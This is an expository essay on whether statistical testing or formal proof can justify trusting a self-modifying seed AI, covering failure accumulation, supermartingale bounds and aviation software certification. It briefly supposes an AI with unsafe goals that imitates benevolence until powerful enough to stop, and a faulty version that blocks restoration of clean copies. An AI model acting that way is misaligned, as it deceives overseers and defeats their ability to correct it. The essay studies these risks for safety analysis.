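# Whether statistical estimates are enough to judge a first seed AI when failure cannot be undone

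## What a seed AI is and why guarantees were asked of it

A seed AI is an AI system that can improve its own design repeatedly, with each version helping to make the next. Before the term existed, the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be clever enough to make themselves cleverer, and would then keep finding improvements until they far surpassed human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), built on this idea to argue that before such a system makes a change that could corrupt its goals, something like a mathematical proof should show that the change is harmless. He argued that good test scores should not be enough, because a small chance of failure recurs with every change and a single failure may be permanent.

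Self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own code, parameters or training procedure, including building a successor to replace itself. A small example is an optimising compiler, which translates a program written by a person into machine instructions and tries to make them run faster. Since the compiler is itself a program, someone can run it on its own source code and get a faster compiler. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, guessed that the first pass might bring a gain of 20 percent and the second 3 percent, and that the gains would stop after a few more rounds. A seed AI, as Yampolskiy describes it, would also have to get better at improving itself, and might replace its whole original method several times. He knew of no working program of that kind in 2015, and how close the systems of 2026 come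 is an empirical question.

Suppose the first pass introduces a fault, so that the new compiler mistranslates one rare kind of instruction. Nobody notices, because the test programs do not contain that instruction. The faulty compiler then builds the next one, which may inherit the fault and add others. Programmers can recover by returning to a saved copy of the old compiler, but the argument for guarantees concerns the case in which nobody can go back.

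### How the demand took shape

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out a goal before he had a method for reaching it. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, even after it has improved itself far beyond the human level. He ruled out any safety measure that depends on the system being unintelligent or believing something false, because it would work only for a while. His ideal was perfect software, which its designers know to be perfectly reliable for reasons they can explain to a non-programmer, though he said real designs would fall short of this.

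The method, formal proof, came from chip-making. A manufacturer cannot patch the circuits of a chip it has already sold, and in 1994 Intel wrote off $475 million over a division error in its Pentium processor. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter drafted in 2006, Yudkowsky (2008) described how engineers use formal proof to verify a chip of 155 million transistors. People guide the search for the proof, and a machine verifies each step. At the time, neither could do this alone, because a person reading ten billion steps would miss an error somewhere, and algorithms without human guidance could not cope with the exponentially growing number of possible steps. Once a machine has checked every step, a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Yudkowsky suggested that a true AI could perhaps combine both abilities when it rewrites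 its own code, inventing large designs as people do and verifying them as machines do. That would be one way for its goals to stay knowably stable through a great many self-modifications.

His remark about weak theorem provers is now out of date. In 2026, Anthropic reported on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each inference. The proof is about 13 million lines long, most of them machine-written. This shows that machines can now produce very long checked proofs of a statement that mathematicians had already made exact and proved. Nobody has yet stated exactly what it means for an AI's goals to survive a rewrite, so the harder half of the analogy is still unresolved.

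Two shorter texts put numbers on this ambition. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a blog post that lists his positions without arguing for them, Yudkowsky (2008) wanted techniques strong enough for a guarantee to last through a billion self-modifications in a row. By default, he expected researchers with shallow insight to build a system that improves itself haphazardly, with its values drifting as it does so. Once the system became clever enough to guarantee its own further changes, whatever values it had by then would be permanently frozen. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) spoke of a million code changes, none of which may have catastrophic effects. Both numbers stand for "a great many" and are not measurements.

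### The claim and its premises

The most careful version of the case for guarantees is in a 2013 post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a draft paper on research by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. The paper is about agents that approve the construction of successors very like themselves, including in their goals. The post adds that proof is meant to keep the total probability of catastrophe from having a significant part that arises afresh at each self-modification. Catastrophe here means a failure so large and irreversible that it can't be corrected later. This aim is narrower than the slogan "prove it safe", and the post disclaims any "chimera of absolute safety-feeling".

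The post's technical phrase is "conditionally independent" failure probability. Suppose that every change so far has gone well. If the next one still carries its own chance of ruin, that chance is the per-step failure probability, and past success does nothing to reduce it. The argument then runs:

1. A seed AI makes a great many changes to itself, one after another.
2. If a test licenses each change, and the test has some chance of passing a ruinous one, then that chance recurs at every change.
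3. Some changes can do damage that nothing later repairs, above all changes to the code that represents or interprets the system's goals.
4. The code runs on a computer chip, which is so nearly deterministic that one can derive what a change to the code will do, at least in the early stages.

Yudkowsky concluded that statistical testing is unsuitable for the changes in premise 3. His example of such testing is an evolutionary algorithm that ranks candidates by their average score on a set of problems. A rewrite that gets the goal wrong in one situation out of a million would barely change that average. He wrote that mathematical proofs are as strong as their axioms. If the axioms are true, every theorem is true, so further proofs add no risk. A false axiom may make many proofs fail together, but the system takes that risk once rather than a million times. So something like mathematical reasoning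 may be appropriate, in the post's words, "for certain particular types of self-modification during some developmental stages". It is not obvious that these include a faster sorting routine, or a late change by a system that has spread far beyond one chip.

Premise 1 depends on what counts as a change. One commenter under the post argued that any agent that takes in information is constantly modifying itself. Another replied that a calculator stores new numbers but never acquires new rules for handling them, and that only new rules should count. This distinction works for calculators but is much harder to draw in a neural network, where the same parameters hold what the system has learned and how it acts. Improvement may also stop early, as it does with the compiler, and a system that makes five large changes faces the risk far fewer times than one that makes a million.

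Premise 3 can hold even if the system wants to keep its present goals. Omohundro (2008) pointed out that a system which alters the description of its own goals in the wrong way will act against its present goals for its entire future, so it has strong reason to be careful. Yudkowsky and colleagues made the same point with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. They added the condition that the AI can correctly foresee the result of the change. The danger is that this condition fails, because even a careful system would make a harmful change if it wrongly predicted that its goals would stay the same.

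Premise 4 conflicts with the view of Nivel and Thórisson, whom Yampolskiy cites, that a system that programs itself has to proceed by experiment because proofs of correctness are intractable. If they are right, Yudkowsky's remedy is unavailable, but his first three premises are unaffected, and being the only option does not make experiment adequate. Another critic, commenting on the 2013 post, doubted that its formal model would resemble any AI that people build. He thought one might as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that tunes its own weightings by counting wins. The post partly concedes this by calling the paper's content very far from how a realistic AI would work. The objection counts against the usefulness of the paper's mathematics, but it has less force against the premises, which would apply just as well to the chess program if losing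 a game could not be undone.

### Estimates, guarantees and bounds

A statistical estimate is a conclusion about a system drawn from a sample of its behaviour, with a stated chance of error. If engineers run a chip's division circuit on ten thousand random pairs of numbers and find no wrong quotient, they can estimate how often it errs. A guarantee follows from stated premises and can fail only if a premise or the reasoning is wrong. The engineers would have a guarantee if they proved from a model of the logic gates that the circuit divides every pair correctly, including the pairs they never tested.

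A provable bound is a limit on a behaviour, or on a failure probability, derived mathematically from stated assumptions. Suppose a device has *n* parts, each part fails with probability at most *q*, independently of the others, and engineers have proved that the device works as long as no more than one part has failed. The device can then malfunction only if at least two parts fail. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts, and the probability that both parts in a given pair fail is at most *q*², so the chance of a malfunction is at most *n*(*n* − 1)*q*²/2. For a thousand parts and a *q* of one in a billion, that is about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Nobody could have established such a low figure by testing whole devices. But *q* comes from measurements on parts, and the independence assumption is a judgement about the world that would be wrong if, for example, the parts shared a power supply.

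When a reader of the 2013 post objected that statistical methods can also deliver bounds, even one as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, Yudkowsky replied that he would gladly accept such a figure for each self-modification, whatever its source, provided the assumptions behind it were true. He expected the assumptions to be the problem. A probabilistic rule for accepting changes could therefore satisfy him in principle, and the argument against testing is about what anyone can honestly assume about a system that keeps changing.

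### Three questions about one system

Discussions of whether a seed AI is "safe" tend to conflate how capable it is, whether its goals survive modification, and whether its actions in the world are safe. Evidence that settles one of these questions may be nearly useless for answering another.

Testing is well suited to measuring capability. The share of sample problems a system solves is an estimate of how well it will do on similar problems. Proof is of little use here. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody, they argued, could have established that it would win by inspecting the program.

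They added that an inspection might have revealed that Deep Blue searches for winning positions and not for losing ones. That is evidence about its goals, drawn from its design. A guarantee in Yudkowsky's sense covers the criterion by which the system chooses its actions, and whether each rewrite preserves that criterion. Tests of behaviour are weaker evidence on this point, however large the sample, because an AI with unsafe goals might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop. Until then, one would see the same good deeds from it as from a safe AI.

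Whether the system's actions are safe depends on the world as well as on the code. A system can keep its goals perfectly and still do harm, because it is mistaken about the facts or because the goals were bad from the start. A rewrite proven to preserve goals will preserve bad ones too. Evidence that the system's actions are safe has to come from trials, monitoring and knowledge of the surroundings. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can verify safe behaviour in every context a general intelligence will meet, and proposed verifying instead what the system is trying to do. They wanted a procedure that never declares an unsafe AI safe, even if it is crude and rejects any number of harmless designs.

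Yudkowsky and colleagues worried less about outcomes because an agent can update its picture of the world and try again when a tactic fails, but a powerful system can also take an action that makes another attempt impossible. A guarantee about its motives would not cover that. Later advocates of proof have asked for more. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want powerful general AI to provably meet requirements that people specify, and they call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AI of that kind. They expect advanced AI to do much of the work through formal verification and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its answers. Such requirements can cover the system's effects on the world, which were not part of the guarantee in the 2013 post.

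### Why it matters that the system is the first

An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down from how many houses burned last year. Yudkowsky (2006), in the draft of the chapter on global risk, observed that AI has no actuarial statistics like those for asteroid strikes. It also has no precisely confirmed theory that could put a tiny upper limit on the probability of disaster, as physicists can for some proposed disasters. For a first seed AI, there are no earlier seed AIs from which to calculate a failure rate. There are many records of weaker systems, but those systems could not do what a seed AI does.

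The system's growing track record does not fill the gap either. If a seed AI has made ten thousand changes to itself without catastrophe, that is some evidence that it is safe. But each change produced a somewhat different system, so the changes are not repeated trials of the same system. Also, anyone still able to read the record will find no catastrophe in it, whatever the risk was.

Yudkowsky looked to engineering for a way around this. Civil engineers can state that a bridge will carry vehicles of up to 30 tons without knowing which of all possible structures would hold. They need only one design for which they can make that claim, with a margin for safety. Similarly, a manufacturer can prove a new chip correct before making a single copy. Both still rely on population data about the parts, since other people have already measured the strength of steel and the failure rate of transistors.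 Such data would exist for a seed AI's chips, but not for the goal-handling code or learned parameters it would be rewriting.

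## How small failure chances add up over many self-modifications

Suppose that engineers somehow knew the per-step failure probability of a seed AI, even though they had no earlier seed AIs to count. Call it *p*, and let it be the same at every change. The system gets through the first change with probability 1 − *p*. If it does, it gets through the second with probability 1 − *p* as well, so it gets through both with probability (1 − *p*)². After *n* changes the chance that no catastrophe has happened is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the total risk is

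1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is almost exactly *e* to the power −*np*, where *e* is about 2.718. The total risk therefore depends on the product *np*. With Yudkowsky's billion changes and a *p* of one in a billion, *np* is 1 and the total risk is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. To hold the total risk to 1% for the same number of changes, *np* must be about 0.01, so *p* must be about 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion.

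| Chance of catastrophe per change | After 5 changes | After a million | After a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 1 in a million | under 0.001% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 1 in a billion | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 billion | under 0.001% | 0.001% | 1% |

Most people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of failure for a single decision. If a system takes that chance a billion times, its probability of survival is less than 1 in 10^430.

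In a forum comment from about the same time as the 2013 post, Yudkowsky used this arithmetic against people who propose a rough safety measure and give it, say, a 40% chance of working. He argued that if each change carries a new chance of corrupting the system's goals, the probability of doom over a billion changes is close to 1, not 60%. He thought that anyone content with 40% would never examine the design closely enough to discover this. The arithmetic partly supports him. A system with a constant failure chance *p* per change has a 40% chance of surviving a billion changes only if *p* is below one in a billion, and few people who say "40%" mean anything like that.

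But someone could also mean a 40% chance that the design has no recurring fault at all. That person's estimate of survival is still 40% after a billion changes, and the formula does not refute it. Yudkowsky rejected it because he had heard many such proposals and judged all of them hopeless. His judgement may be good, but it is a different kind of evidence from the arithmetic.

### When the chance falls from one change to the next

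The chance of catastrophe, *p*, can vary from one change to the next. If *p*₁ is the chance at the first change, *p*₂ the chance at the second given that the first went well, and so on, then the probability of never failing is the infinite product (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)… If every chance is below 1, this product is above zero exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite.

Since 1 − *p* is never more than *e* to the power −*p*, the product of the survival chances is never more than *e* to the power of minus the sum of the failure chances. If that sum grows without limit, the product shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite, the failure chances from some change onwards add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the system survives all those later changes with a probability above one half.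 It also has some chance of surviving the finite number of earlier changes, and multiplying the two probabilities gives a number above zero.

Two examples show why it matters whether the failure chances have a finite sum. If the chances for successive changes are 1/2², 1/3², 1/4² and so on, the early ones are high, but their sum is finite and the probability of never failing is exactly one half. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The probability of surviving *n* changes is then 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero as *n* grows.

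Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, used the same condition to ask whether anything could live forever. They found that if the risk at time *t* is proportional to 1/*t*^α, the total risk is bounded when α is greater than 1 and unbounded when α equals 1. So the risk has to keep falling, and fast enough. A system that accepts a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of corrupted goals at each change, because more checking would waste computing power, has a total risk of about 10% after a billion changes and 63% after ten billion.

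The condition applies to an endless sequence of changes, but the risk that matters for a real system is the total over the changes it will actually make. If the chance of failure at the *n*th change is 0.01/*n*, the sum diverges and failure is certain eventually, but the total risk over the first billion changes is only about 19%. If the chance is 0.01/*n*², the total risk stays below about 1.6% however many changes the system makes.

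A commenter under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* objected to Yudkowsky that the chance of critical failure could fall with each modification. If the chances are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total is less than 2%. Another reader asked what would make them fall. People or weaker AIs might solve many problems for the system between changes, but this reader found it implausible that they would have the time, and absurd to suppose that anyone could know the figures in advance. The first commenter replied that the Chinese economy stagnated for a long time and now grows fairly reliably, and expected AI to become more stable in the same way. The comparison is weak because an economy can survive decades of failure and then improve, while a seed AI would have to get through its early changes, when the chances of failure are highest, without a single catastrophe.

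### Separate failures and a shared one

Two imaginary gates, which accept or reject proposed changes, illustrate the post's worry about "conditionally independent" failure. The first has an independent 1% chance of passing a ruinous change at each decision. The total risk is 63% after a hundred changes and over 99.99% after a thousand. The second gate accepts only changes that come with a proof from a fixed list of axioms. There is a 1% chance that at least one axiom is false, but if all of them are true, no change the gate accepts is ruinous. The total risk is therefore at most 1%, even after a billion changes, because every proof relies on the same axioms.

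Suppose there is a 1% chance that one of the system's axioms is false, and that a false axiom has a one in a thousand chance of causing catastrophe at each change. The chance of ruin at the first change is then 1% of one in a thousand, or 10⁻⁵. After ten thousand changes without trouble, the axioms are very probably true, because a false one would almost certainly have caused a catastrophe by then. The chance of ruin at the next change has fallen to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it keeps falling. The total chance of ruin over all changes never passes 1%, because ruin in this example requires a false axiom. The 1% is an assumption and would have to be estimated separately.

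One commenter argued that failures in a system built from rules of thumb, like those in a proof-based system, can't be independent, because the design either contains a flaw that corrupts its rewrites or doesn't. A run of good changes is then evidence that there is no large flaw, but it is little evidence about a rare one. This is a fair correction to the simple formula, which treats *p* as known and fixed. Proofs still have an advantage, because a proof gate with true axioms has no remaining failure rate, while a test that works exactly as designed will usually still miss some bad changes, and that risk recurs with each modification.

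### Steinhardt's supermartingale

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, replied to Yudkowsky under the 2013 post that mathematical logic was not the only way to keep failures from accumulating. He would first try a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds its present value. Each step towards failure has to be balanced in probability by a step away from it. He wrote that such a process can be used to bound the chance of failure over extremely long periods, even if every step involves real randomness.

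The derivation of the bound uses a danger score for the system, ranging from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that catastrophe has happened, and the score then stays at 1 forever. *X*₀ is the score at the start, and *X*ₙ is the score after *n* changes.

1. At each change the expected next score is no higher than the present one, so the expected value of *X*ₙ is at most *X*₀.
2. *X*ₙ equals 1 in every course of events where catastrophe has happened by then, and it is at least 0 in all others. Its expected value is therefore at least the probability of catastrophe.
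3. So the probability of catastrophe within *n* changes is at most *X*₀. Since *n* does not appear in this limit, it holds however long the system continues.

A system that starts with a score of 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of ever failing. Suppose each change either doubles the score or lowers it to 0 for good, with equal chances. After six doublings in a row, the score is 0.64. Another doubling would take it above 1, so suppose the next change raises it to exactly 1, which means failure, with probability 0.64 and otherwise lowers it to 0. The expected score stays the same at every step. The chance of six doublings is 1/64, so the total chance of failure is 1/64 times 0.64, which is exactly 0.01. The system takes large risks, including a final change with a 64% chance of failure, but it reaches that change only if all six doublings happen. In every other case, its score has already fallen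 to 0 and the danger is gone.

The same reasoning gives a more general result, known as Ville's inequality, for a score that has no ceiling but never goes below 0. The chance that the score ever reaches a level *c* is at most *X*₀/*c*. If the process is stopped when the score first reaches *c*, the expected value of the stopped score is at most *X*₀. That expected value is also at least *c* times the probability of reaching *c*, so the probability can't exceed *X*₀/*c*.

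Benja Fallenstein, who studied mathematical models of behaviour at Bristol University and had attended MIRI's workshops, worked out what Steinhardt's suggestion might mean. She imagined the leader of an intergalactic civilisation that controls some fraction of all resources and dies out if that fraction ever reaches zero. If the leader finds a strategy that keeps the expected fraction from ever falling, the civilisation's chance of surviving forever is at least as large as its present fraction. Steinhardt pointed out that this is strictly a submartingale, because the score measures safety and the inequality is therefore reversed. For an AI, some measure of the system's quality would replace the fraction of resources.

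She then objected that asking for such a process seemed mostly to restate the wish for no independent chance of failure at each step, without explaining how to achieve that.

The arithmetic supports her claim. Suppose a system starts with a score of 0.01 and faces a fixed one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin at every change. To keep the expected score from rising, its score must drop by about 0.001 after each change it survives, so it reaches zero after about ten changes. The system must then stop changing itself, unless later changes can be made safer. With a chance of 10⁻¹¹ per change, the score lasts for about a billion changes, the same number the accumulation formula gave for a total risk of 1%. So a system that meets the supermartingale condition is still subject to that formula, and the condition can't hold forever if the chance of ruin per change stays constant.

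Steinhardt granted that the idea might in some sense be a rephrasing, but he thought a good rephrasing was valuable because it suggested what to try. One could let a system take a risk only if it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks by as much. A single quantity would combine the danger to humanity with the system's uncertainty about the world and about what people want, and the system would never take an action that raised the expected value of that quantity.

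This is a proposal for how a system should choose its actions. It would, for example, permit a risky experiment early on and forbid the same experiment once there was little left to learn from it. But he added that the expectation had to come from a probability distribution that one has reason to think is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Small errors in the expectation also accumulate. If the system underestimates the expected rise in danger by 10⁻¹¹ at each change, the limit of 1% becomes 2% after a billion changes. If it underestimates the rise by 10⁻⁹ each time, the limit exceeds 100% and is therefore worthless.

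Yudkowsky said he had no idea how to start on the problem if someone said "martingale" to him, or where the base statistical guarantees would come from. He wrote that testing could provide them only if the cases were independent draws from one unchanging distribution, because otherwise every shift in context would break the guarantee. Engineers who have measured how often a system's edits to its sorting routines go wrong still don't know how often its edits to its planner will.

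Another reader correctly objected that many statistical tests do not need independent draws. The supermartingale bound is one example, since the derivation above never assumed that the steps were independent or alike. It did assume that the expected score does not rise at any step, including steps taken under conditions that nobody has sampled. Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant that all statistical reasoning fails once conditions change, but nobody in the exchange answered his question about where the assurance for each new step would come from. Designers have since built gates on related principles, but they still need a reason to believe that the gates' assumptions hold at each decision.

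### How many risky changes would there be?

The total risk depends on how many changes could cause a catastrophe, which may be far fewer than a billion. If only one change in a million can affect the system's goals, a billion changes include a thousand dangerous ones. For a total risk of 1%, each dangerous change could then have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a million times the one in 100 billion allowed if all billion changes were dangerous.

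One way to bring the number down is to limit what the system may change. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, confines self-modification to a small add-on that steers a trained model and to the software around it, while the model itself stays frozen. This leaves much less to guard, but the add-on may well be the part that most affects what the system pursues. Changes to the procedure that judges later changes are also dangerous. A participant in a forum discussion recalled that Eurisko, an early program that altered its own rules, could break itself so badly that its programmer had to notice and restart it.

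The number also depends on what counts as one change. One participant in the later discussion would not count gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps during training, because the system does not choose when to run it or on what data. Another pointed out that nobody checks those adjustments one by one.

If one counts only finished models, *n* might be in the dozens, but counting differently does not by itself remove any risk. Suppose a system submits a thousand edits as one bundle. If the risk comes from the edits, the bundle is about a thousand times as risky as a single edit, and the total risk is unchanged. Bundling helps if the risk comes from the checks, because each check has a fixed chance of error, or if the system can check one bundle far more carefully than it could check each of a thousand edits.

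Many bad changes may also be reversible. The participant who would not count gradient descent expected that a faulty change would usually make a system somewhat worse at its work without turning it against people. They also expected the system to remain competent enough to notice and undo the change. OpenAI's bots for the video game Dota 2 did fairly well even though a bug penalised them for reaching level 25. A careful system could try each change on a copy of itself first.

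This is a reasonable account of ordinary bugs, and it probably means that most of the billion changes shouldn't be counted as risks. But if such checks caught 99.9% of the changes that would otherwise end in catastrophe, a chance of one in a million per change would fall to one in a billion, and the chance of at least one catastrophe over a billion changes would still be about 63%. Another participant feared that a system would make changes that each seemed worth the risk, even though accepting that much risk every time would probably lead to disaster.

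Saved copies of earlier versions give further protection. Sandberg and Armstrong calculated how many copies a thing needs to have a chance of lasting forever. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of destruction in a given period, and surviving copies quickly replace lost ones, it is enough to add a copy each time the elapsed time has grown fivefold. That means 13 copies after a billion periods, and the chance of never losing them all is about 44%. They warned, however, that in reality risks that affect all copies alike would probably dominate. A flaw in a seed AI's goals is such a risk if every saved version contains it. A clean copy is also useless if the faulty version can prevent anyone from restoring it.

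One of Yudkowsky's critics argued that the system might fix the faults it started with, since the fourth or tenth generation might repair a bug that we can't assume would last through a billion rounds of redesign. The reply was that a fault may lie in the code that decides what counts as a fault, in which case the system has no reason to correct it and may add more. Another commenter distinguished capability from goals. A system that changes itself haphazardly may come to work well, because versions that work badly lose out, but no comparable pressure moves it towards the particular goal its makers intended. It is therefore doubtful that greater intelligence alone would reduce the chance of corrupted goals. That chance would fall if the system already aimed to preserve its goals and used its growing ability to do so. Much therefore depends on the earliest changes.

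In an interview, MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein argued that a real seed AI would probably need something very much like formal proof for most of its changes. In a later exchange, she asked Steinhardt to imagine a whole-brain emulation of himself, a computer simulation of his brain that thinks as he does. The emulation tries to become superintelligent while keeping its values, through billions of mostly small changes, and it judges each one by careful human reasoning. She expected the emulation to end up with very different values or stop functioning, unless it worked out how much confidence each change required, realised it could not reach that level, and decided not to make the changes.

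If the emulation stops, then *n* is partly a choice. A cautious system can keep its total risk low by making fewer changes, though it will then improve less. Steinhardt did not defend the emulation. Fallenstein asked whether he believed that human reasoning could not safely guide repeated self-modification, but that its existence made it likely that some other kind of reasoning could, one closer to human thought than to logic and still safe enough. He answered that this was essentially right, with some hedges. She thought such reasoning was possible but not very likely, and asked how anyone would find it. Steinhardt complained that the case for working on logic was very abstract and that MIRI had produced no concrete example to support it. Fallenstein replied that she could not write down a real self-rewriting AI that ran into trouble, because she could not write down a real general AI of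 any kind.

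## What failure-free testing can and cannot show

For the total risk of catastrophe over a billion dangerous changes to be 1%, each change must have about a 10⁻¹¹ chance of causing one. Suppose engineers try to show that a system meets this figure by running it *n* times under independently chosen conditions, and it never fails.

If the true chance of failure per trial is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is again roughly *e* to the power −*np*. When *p* equals 3/*n*, this is *e*⁻³, or just under 5%. A system with a failure rate above 3/*n* would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test runs. After a clean run, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, which they call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, this upper limit is one in a thousand. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9.

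The engineers need about 3 × 10¹¹ trials without a failure to show a failure rate as low as 10⁻¹¹. At one trial per second, that takes about 9,500 years. A million copies running in parallel would finish in three and a half days, so that much testing is plausible for fast software. But if each of a billion changes needed its own set of tests, the million copies would take 9.5 million years.

One could instead count each change as a trial. A billion changes without catastrophe would put *p* below 3 × 10⁻⁹. If *p* were just below that limit, the next billion changes would still have about a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe.

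A system that makes only a few large changes needs far fewer trials. With five changes and a total risk of 1%, each change may carry a risk of 0.2%, and 1,500 trials per change without a failure are enough. The test conditions still have to resemble those in which the system will act. Engineers also can't include the catastrophe in a test, so they have to count a harmless stand-in, such as an attempt to take over a simulated network, and recognise it when it happens.

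### The same record under different priors

A Bayesian statistician starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates that expresses her beliefs before the tests, and updates it on the results. Suppose she considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After *n* clean trials, her probability that the rate exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁺¹, which gives almost the same limit as the rule of three. Her probability that the next *m* trials will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is about one half when *m* equals *n*.

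Other priors lead to very different conclusions. The table shows what three statisticians would conclude from the same 1,000 clean trials.

| Belief before the tests | Chance of a failure in the next billion trials |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate is equally likely | practically 100% |
| 50% that the system never fails, 50% that every rate is equally likely | 0.1% |
| 50% that the system never fails, 50% that it fails once in a million trials | 50% |

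In the second row, a perfect system was certain to pass the tests, while a system with a randomly chosen failure rate had only a 1 in 1,001 chance. The clean record is therefore strong evidence of perfection. In the third row, the faulty system had a 99.9% chance of passing, so the clean record barely changes the statistician's estimate of how likely the system is to be perfect.

All three did the arithmetic correctly. Yudkowsky worries about a rewrite that gets the goal wrong in one situation out of a million. That worry belongs in the third row, where a thousand more failure-free trials would not help either.

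### What safety engineers found

Aircraft engineers ran into this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines systems whose designers demand a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ for ten hours, the average time to a failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and a single failure is a very poor basis for an estimate.

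They then asked whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, and the logarithms of these probabilities lay roughly on a straight line. A system that reads ten inputs per second needs a failure probability per input of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to meet the ten-hour target. If the line continued that far, the program would reach that probability after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For six such programs, the times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

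Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, reaching the same target takes only 1.3 years of testing. A seed AI that rarely changes itself might look like such a system, but Butler and Finelli assumed a constant chance of failure per input. They noted that if this chance varied over the mission, testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which would take even more testing.

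Redundancy can make failure much rarer, but how much rarer depends on whether the programs fail independently. If two separately written programs each fail on one input in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together on one input in 100 million. But if just one in a hundred of the first program's failures comes from an input that also defeats the second, they fail together on one in a million. To rule this out by experiment, testers would have to measure the joint failure rate, which is as hard as measuring the reliability of a single very good program. Butler and Finelli also judged the arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it. Some inputs are hard, and programmers working separately may all get them wrong.

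Past experience is no substitute either. Another 1993 paper, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini on validating software of ultra-high dependability, reached much the same conclusion. As *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) restates their result, someone who has seen *n* hours without a failure, and knows nothing else, should put the chance of another *n* hours without one at about 50%, which matches the one half from the equal-likelihood prior above. A record with other programs has the same weakness. If a company's last thousand programs were all free of catastrophic faults, and the next one is drawn from the same population, its chance of such a fault is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. That would be a good start for an ordinary program, but there is no such population for a first seed AI.

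Standards writers have largely accepted these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

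### How aviation certifies software all the same

Commercial aircraft nevertheless use software that must meet a target of about 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Regulators require such a failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of all aircraft of a type, which make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights if the type is modern. The safety record suggests that certification works. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that most of the confidence comes from understanding how the system works.

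Engineers list the hazards and redesign the system to remove or contain them. They then write precise requirements for the critical parts and must show that the specifications meet those requirements, that the code meets the specifications, and that any code the specifications don't call for is harmless. An assurance case sets out the evidence and reasoning for each claim so that others can challenge them.

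Suppose that, before testing, the assurance case has made the engineers 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous fault. Bloomfield and Rushby state that after *n* hours without failure, the engineers can expect another 10*n*, while a tester without prior knowledge could give only even odds on another *n*. The method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the worst-case assumption about the remaining 5%. In this example, the worst case is a fault with a roughly one in four chance of appearing during *n* hours, and even then the chance of another 10*n* hours without failure is about 96%.

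They combine this with a gradual start. An airline that flies a few aircraft of a new type for a year might need confidence in only 100,000 hours of flight, which requires 10,000 hours of testing. If the first year goes well, that record supports a prediction for a larger fleet in the second year.

Most of that 96% comes from the engineers' 95% confidence before testing, because the tests do little to rule out a very rare fault. Over an unlimited future, the worst-case risk stays at 5%, since a fault can be too rare to appear in the tests and still appear eventually. To hold a seed AI's total risk to 1% in this way, its builders would have to be 99% confident beforehand that it contains no catastrophic fault. The gradual start would also be much less useful for a seed AI, because it changes its own design, whereas the aircraft that fly in the second year have the same design as those that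 flew in the first.

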